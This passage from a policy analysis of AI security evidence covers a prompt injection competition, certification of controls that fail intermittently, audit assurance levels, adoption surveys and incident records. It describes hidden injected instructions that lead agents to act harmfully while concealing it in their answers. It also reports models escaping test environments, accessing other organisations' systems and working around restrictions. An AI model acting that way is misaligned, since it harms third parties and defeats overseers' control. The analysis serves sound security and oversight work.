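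A smaller result in the evaluation matters more for AI. DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that held a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, but not for Cyber Essentials. 42% of them said they met only some of the five basic Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-reported, but the result is plausible because a management certificate does not guarantee any particular safeguard. A buyer of AI agents might therefore learn more from a short test of what each agent can access than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

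Patching contributed more than any of the other four controls, and prompt injection has no patch.

### Thirteen models under attack

A public competition in late 2025 measured how often indirect prompt injections succeed. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI developers and NIST's CAISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The models worked as agents that handled emails, code or web pages in which the attackers had hidden instructions. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no hint of it.

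Attackers breached every model, 8,648 times in all. Success rates ran from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the most robust model failed at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. Breaches accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. More capable models were only slightly harder to breach, and that difference could be due to chance. Robustness seemed to depend more on how each developer trained its models.

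These rates do not predict how often real agents will fail. The attackers could read the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger, which a real attacker would usually have to find out. The organisers also switched off extra reasoning for most models, which may have made those models easier to trick. But each attacker got only one message per attempt and could not adapt it to the agent's responses. The paper treats its figures as an upper limit for attacks of that kind.

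Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. This would be a serious conflict of interest in an audit, since these companies made several of the tested models. The organisers limited the risk by hiding the models' names from the attackers. The models are already old, but the organisers wanted to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in nearly every month from April to August 2026.

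### Certifying a control that sometimes fails

When a control fails only some of the time, whether it passes a test depends on how many attempts the tester makes. If each attempt succeeded independently at the competition's average rates, ten attempts on the weakest model would all fail 41% of the time. With 100 attempts, a tester would almost certainly breach the weakest model but would still fail to breach the strongest 61% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that a model's rate is below 0.5%, a tester would need about 600 attempts in a row without a success.

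Real attack attempts are not independent, because skilled attackers reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran a selection of successful attacks. Those that had beaten the strongest model worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A tester who practises on easy targets could therefore pass a strong model without learning much about it. Attacks also often failed when repeated on the model they had first beaten, so one failed attempt does not prove that a developer has fixed the weakness.

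Testers rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with specified tools, so a jeweller can choose one to suit the stock and the alarm. A certificate for an AI agent could likewise give the measured success rate, the number and skill of the attackers, the time they had, and the exact version of the model and its safeguards. It should lapse when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. NIST's proof about fixed guardrails is another reason not to make certificates permanent.

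The harm from a successful attack matters as much as its likelihood. A 1% attack success rate may be acceptable for an agent that can only read one folder, but an agent that can move money needs a control outside the model, such as a person who approves each payment. A certifier can check that control far more conclusively than the model's resistance to attacks, by trying to make a payment without approval. Somebody has to monitor the agent's other actions as well as its final answer, because the attacks in the competition were designed to leave that answer looking normal.

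### Levels of assurance and withheld tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, published the paper with more than 30 other researchers when he launched the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The table also draws on the summary in *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

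| Level | Time | What auditors see |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks | Some non-public information |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to key systems, log samples, unredacted safety documents and interviews with staff |
| AAL-3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, over years | Everything, including computing hardware, with methods meant to catch active deception |

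The lowest level, AAL-1, roughly matches current practice, according to The Decoder. The proposal urges frontier developers to get AAL-1 audits immediately and then move to AAL-2, where auditors could switch off a model's safeguards to see how much depends on each one. That is a reasonable next step, because testing only the finished product cannot distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one with a good filter.

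The scale measures time and access. Gujarat's auditors had both, and could visit the plants and sample the smoke, but they had little reason to report what they found. A high level would therefore provide little assurance if the developer could replace an auditor whose conclusions it disliked. Also, if an AAL-3 audit takes years, the developer will have replaced its models by the end, so readers will learn more from the result about the company's practices than about any one model.

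Nobody has yet shown that auditors at a higher level find more weaknesses. Researchers could test this much as Rahaman and colleagues tested the card scanners. A developer could plant known weaknesses in a copy of its systems, such as an agent with excessive permissions or a disabled log, and send in auditors at different levels without telling them. Developers might resist because the results could embarrass them, but such a test would cost far less than requiring years of deep auditing on the assumption that it works.

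The scale's backers also have interests in the outcome. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own certification for AI agents, and employees of leading AI companies. The developers prefer a smaller role for outsiders, and their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them. That is true of prevention, since an auditor cannot run a company's security. The argument is weaker for evidence, because a company's own tests have the same conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial measured.

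NIST is working on a different weakness, tests whose answers have leaked. It has described coding agents that found the solutions to a benchmark in a project's own history. In July 2026 it launched an evaluation programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers have never seen. Data owners supply unpublished datasets and a task, and developers submit their models (Defense One, 2026). NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and uses the same measures for every model (NIST, 2026). This makes it much harder for a model to score well by memorising answers.

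The programme does not yet measure security. Its first three tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and participation is voluntary, so developers who expect to do badly can stay away. The method would also need to change for security, because attackers adapt to the model, unlike the contents of an image. When Dziemian and colleagues tried their stored attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part in the competition, 16% worked, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody had yet looked for attacks suited to the newer model, so the comparison probably overstates its security. A withheld security test would have to include new attacks in each round, designed against the models that developers had just submitted.

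## Surveys of adoption and reports of incidents

Surveys are the main evidence of how many organisations have installed safeguards, whereas controlled tests measure how well safeguards work once installed. Survey results depend heavily on whom the researchers ask. In one international survey, 11% of organisations had no policy on responsible AI, while in another from about the same period, 68% had no AI governance policy.

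The 11% comes from a survey that Stanford University's AI Index ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations answered in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents all had responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment, so a firm with nobody in such a role was unlikely to be included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives most of the detailed results.

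The 68% comes from an IBM and Ponemon Institute study of 602 organisations, all of which had recently suffered a data breach. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* explains that almost half of the 68% were still drafting a policy, and that IBM sells the identity and encryption products that the findings favour. McKinsey also has a commercial interest, because it sells advice on AI.

The soundest figures come from a British survey, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which drew a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent businesses across the country. It covers corner shops as well as banks, and its sponsor has no product to sell. However, it is only a rough guide to American firms, which face different laws and customers.

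### Adoption by stage

| Measure | Who answered | Share | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 influences decisions on responsible AI | McKinsey survey | 36% | Endorsed at most |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework influences them | McKinsey survey | 33% | Endorsed at most |
| Actively reduces cybersecurity risks from AI | McKinsey survey | 61% | Implemented, by their own account |
| Actively reduces the risk of unintended actions by AI | McKinsey survey | 29% | Implemented, by their own account |
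| Uses access controls on AI models and data | Breached organisations in the IBM study | 40% | Implemented, by their own account |
| Has security practices for AI | UK businesses using or considering AI, DSIT survey | 24% | Implemented, by their own account |
| Has all five Cyber Essentials controls | UK businesses, DSIT survey | 24% | Implemented, by their own account |
| Adheres to Cyber Essentials | UK businesses, DSIT survey | 5% | Verified lightly |
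| Adheres to Cyber Essentials Plus | UK businesses, DSIT survey | 2% | Verified by outside testing |

The first two figures are weak evidence that anyone uses the standards. A manager who had skimmed ISO/IEC 42001 before writing a policy could truthfully say that it had influenced the firm. The survey also listed both documents for the first time, so it cannot show whether their influence is growing.

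The 24% with AI security practices could include businesses that only had a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot. That 24% is a share of the 31% of British businesses that were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, so about 7% of all businesses had any such practice. Among the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, another 38% planned to introduce a practice within a year, and 31% had no plans. Some of those with no plans were only considering buying AI and had little to protect yet.

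Few firms that adopt security controls go on to have them checked by outsiders, even when a scheme is old and cheap. Britain launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. Among businesses that report having its five controls, about one in five say they adhere to the scheme, and about one in 12 say they adhere to the version with outside testing. More businesses report the controls (24%) than have heard of the scheme (17%), so counting only certificates would greatly understate how many firms have basic safeguards.

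The share of large businesses holding Cyber Essentials rose from 21% to 35% in a year, and the share that require it of their suppliers rose from 10% to 26%. In interviews, firms said they sought the certificate because clients asked for it or because insurance would cost much more without it. DSIT surveyed only 155 large businesses, so each figure could be off by several points, but the increases are too big to be chance. They are some of the best available evidence that buyers can speed up verification without a statute.

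Nobody checked the answers behind these figures, including the ones about certificates. Ipsos, which ran the British survey, asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security, but 18% of businesses could not say whether they held Cyber Essentials or ISO/IEC 27001. A respondent may also honestly report a control without knowing that it has lapsed. The shop with planted flaws passed professional scans, so a manager's impression deserves even less trust than a scan.

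Verified adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to find by looking at individual companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024 and passed a follow-up audit a year later with no findings. These outside checks covered only how Amazon manages those services. Certifiers have also needed time to get accredited. According to CEPA, a policy institute, Britain's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution to certify companies only in January 2026, 25 months after the standard came out.

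### Breached firms and missing access controls

The most quoted number on AI security controls comes from the IBM study. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Since 40% of organisations in the study used access controls, the figure should have been nearer 60% if the controls made no difference.

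That comparison suggests that access controls help, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. It rests on two different questions, one about using access controls at all and the other about having proper ones. After a breach through an AI system, almost anyone would concede that its access controls weren't proper. The study also has no comparison group of firms that avoided a breach. The details of the breaches are a little more informative. Joos (2026) notes that in about one in five affected companies, the attacker entered through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service, all of which security teams have had to protect for years.

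ComplexDiscovery reports that five of the six AI governance controls that IBM measured in both years had become less common. The study covers a new set of breached organisations each year, so the drop may reflect which organisations were breached rather than a change among firms in general.

### Federal agencies and their inventories

Adoption can be hard to count even when a rule is binding. When the April 2026 deadline for high-impact federal AI passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the White House budget office's requirements. Some had finished, a few seemed to have missed the date entirely, and others had reclassified systems. FedScoop later reported that several agencies had changed their public inventories around the deadline, in some cases removing the "high-impact" label.

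Some of this relabelling may have been justified, because the definition is vague and agencies had been listing systems in a hurry. They reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. But relabelling a system that falls short raises an agency's compliance rate without changing the system. An outside body would have to review a sample of the relabelled systems to estimate how many of the changes were justified.

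### What organisations say is stopping them

In the McKinsey survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, up from 51% a year earlier. Next came budgets (48%), uncertainty about regulation (41%) and technical limitations (38%). Only 14% named a lack of support from executives. When asked about obstacles to using AI agents at full scale, 62% named security and risk, while technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty were each named by 38%.

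If firms mostly lack knowledge, clearer guidance and trained staff would help more than a mandate. But the respondents are people who would run the training and spend the budget, and people answering such surveys rarely give the reason that economic theory predicts, which is that someone else would bear much of the loss. A firm in that position would probably say it lacks money. The survey also doesn't separate firms that don't know what to do from firms whose suppliers won't let them do it.

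The British interviews include a large manufacturer whose machines run on old software that could never pass Cyber Essentials. They also include a medium-sized retailer or wholesaler that bought customer-management software from a new supplier after telling it that the product lacked a second login factor. Neither firm needed another guideline, but the second firm's problem would have been easier to solve if enough other customers had refused to buy the product.

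Firms that want to use agents but worry about their security have a commercial reason to want a standard they can trust, which could speed up adoption. The same survey suggests that they have not got far by themselves, since 44% considered unintended actions by AI a relevant risk but only 29% were doing something about it.

### What the developers publish

Frontier developers disclosed less about how they build and test their models in 2025 than in 2024. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies' disclosure out of 100, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine well-known safety and responsibility tests, and found that most results were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the tests, whereas nearly all the developers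 reported results on the same few mathematics and coding tests.

Despite the blanks, the companies do test for safety, by running their own tests and attacking their own models. But each does it differently, so a buyer can compare two models on mathematics but not on resistance to misuse. Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, which puts it at the verified stage for that standard, but its models still got into other organisations' systems in 2026.

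### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models had reached a database at Hugging Face. Mascellino writes that by the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

Anthropic reported more incidents on 9 October. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites were run by American government agencies, and in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in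 detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's remedy was to return to the old precaution of keeping test systems off the open internet. OpenAI already had a boundary, but the models got past it through a flaw that nobody knew about and that no baseline could have listed. In the Philadelphia case, the more serious failure was in monitoring, since a false tip does little damage but a company that takes two months to notice one could miss something worse. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover both containment and detection, but they came out after these incidents.

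The companies published these accounts voluntarily. Three of the Accord's six signatories had done so by the end of September, and the other three may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them or kept quiet. A company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents, so ranking developers by the number they disclose would penalize the careful ones. The companies also decide how to describe the harm. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, a September bill, would address part of this problem by creating a five-member federal body that would investigate major incidents but have no regulatory powers, according to ExecutiveGov.

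### Why public incident counts help so little

Public databases show a steep rise in reported AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission, recorded 362 for 2025, up from 233 a year earlier. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, automatically collects news stories in many languages and recorded 435 incidents in January 2026.

Both databases depend on news coverage, and the first leans towards the English-language press. Most of the incidents they count have little to do with AI security. Stanford HAI highlights a chatbot that praised Hitler, deepfakes of a Chinese actor and fake shopping websites. Limiting what an AI agent may access would have prevented none of these. A quiet theft of model weights would probably never make the news, since the thief takes a copy and leaves the original.

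Surveys of firms do not give a reliable count of incidents either. In the McKinsey survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, the same as a year before, but the survey counted only events that harmed people, property, rights or critical infrastructure. In the IBM study, which covered only firms that had already been breached, 43% had a security incident involving "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval. The share of McKinsey's respondents who rated their response to incidents as excellent fell from 28% to 18%, but the latest figure is based on about 40 organisations.

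Cyber security has better records because it has spent decades building them. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2026), they rely on a unique identifier for each publicly known flaw, shared vocabularies, and reporting duties that bring in first-hand information. The university suggested linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, so that investigators could trace a failure back to the system's purpose and makers. Judging by the relabelled federal inventories, somebody would have to check the registers first.

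### AI-assisted attacks on ordinary systems

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using autonomous tools designed to test a company's defences, some of them free to download. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the tools look for systems exposed to the internet, try lists of weak passwords and abuse the interfaces that let programs exchange data. Several organisations suffered intrusions or lost services. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers paired the tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

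The centre judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen, CyberScoop reported. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than older ones but relied on the same weaknesses. Strong passwords and fewer exposed systems would have helped a lot. The three-day patching deadlines that CISA set in June would have done little, because the attackers weren't exploiting known flaws that victims had failed to patch.

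The NCSC's annual figures fit this. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 of them nationally significant.

This evidence has limits. The NCSC promotes Cyber Essentials, so it was unlikely to conclude that the basics don't work. It also knows mainly about attacks that someone noticed and reported, and clumsy, noisy attacks are easier to notice. Finally, these attacks used AI against ordinary computers, so they are evidence about AI security only to the extent that AI systems share the same networks and passwords, as most do.

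### Gaps in monitoring and evidence

The NIST workshop in May 2026 dealt with how an organisation can work out why its own agent misbehaved, which good passwords don't help with. One speaker, Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity, argued in his abstract (NIST, 2026) that the usual stages of incident response still apply, but that each has a weak point when the system is an agent. The warning signs may appear only in the model's reasoning. Responders have to cut off the agent's authority to act. Recovery has to produce evidence for overseers as well as repaired software. Investigators can reconstruct what happened only if somebody captured the right records before the incident. In his view, existing incident plans therefore don't already cover AI, but organisations don't need entirely new ones.

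The last point is a good candidate for an early standard, since logging can't be turned on retroactively. But the organisation using an agent often doesn't hold the records. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control them, and that participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, duties to report incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. A purchasing rule could require such clauses now, before anyone agrees on how to monitor a model's reasoning.

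Full records of prompts and outputs can help an investigator, but they may also contain patients' details or trade secrets. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a tension between keeping these records and protecting them. Participants also warned that an agent may do damage faster than a person can react, in which case a log would help explain the failure but not prevent it.

NIST had heard similar complaints about monitoring before the workshop. A report from its AI testing centre, NIST (2026), drew on three workshops in 2025 and a literature review, and recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI after release. Poor arrangements for sharing information about incidents came up across several kinds of monitoring. The 2025 workshops attracted volunteers who already cared about the subject, so they help identify problems but are poor evidence of how common each one is.

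### Broad basics or deeper checks at a few developers

One reading of the evidence is that the country should get a short list of known controls into as many organisations as possible, as fast as possible. The NCSC's account supports this reading, and so do the surveys, which find that most firms have no security practice for AI. None of these controls would have to wait for research. On this view, three more years of work on testing frontier models would be a distraction while intruders get in using default passwords.

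But the number of incidents a control stops is a poor measure of the harm it prevents, because the common ones do little damage. In the DSIT survey, 43% of British businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. The median cost of the worst one was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Losses are concentrated in a few disasters that a survey of this size can barely detect, such as the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. A baseline would prevent some disasters too, since large victims also have weak passwords.

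The other reading of the evidence focuses on possible disasters. A few developers build models that can find unknown security flaws and combine them, as OpenAI's two models did in July. The known harm was small, but a more capable model, or one that a foreign government had stolen, might do far more. The past year's incident counts don't show how likely that is. Basic security measures would not be enough, because the models got past a boundary that was already in place.

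The evidence for this second reading is thin, a handful of cases that the companies described themselves, but it is the kind one would expect to see early if the reading were right. The lab incidents also partly support the first reading, because some involved test systems with live internet access and unwanted actions that nobody noticed for weeks, which are basic failures at some of the most expert companies in the world.

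For most organisations the two readings don't conflict. A hospital that needs stronger passwords doesn't need a team of frontier-model testers, and purchasing rules and scans can help it without them. The conflict is over how to use the small staff at NIST and its testing centre, who would both write the baseline for agents and examine the developers' models. A developer can disconnect a test environment from the internet in an afternoon, but finding out whether the environment would contain its next model takes skilled outsiders, who would have to repeat the test for each later model.
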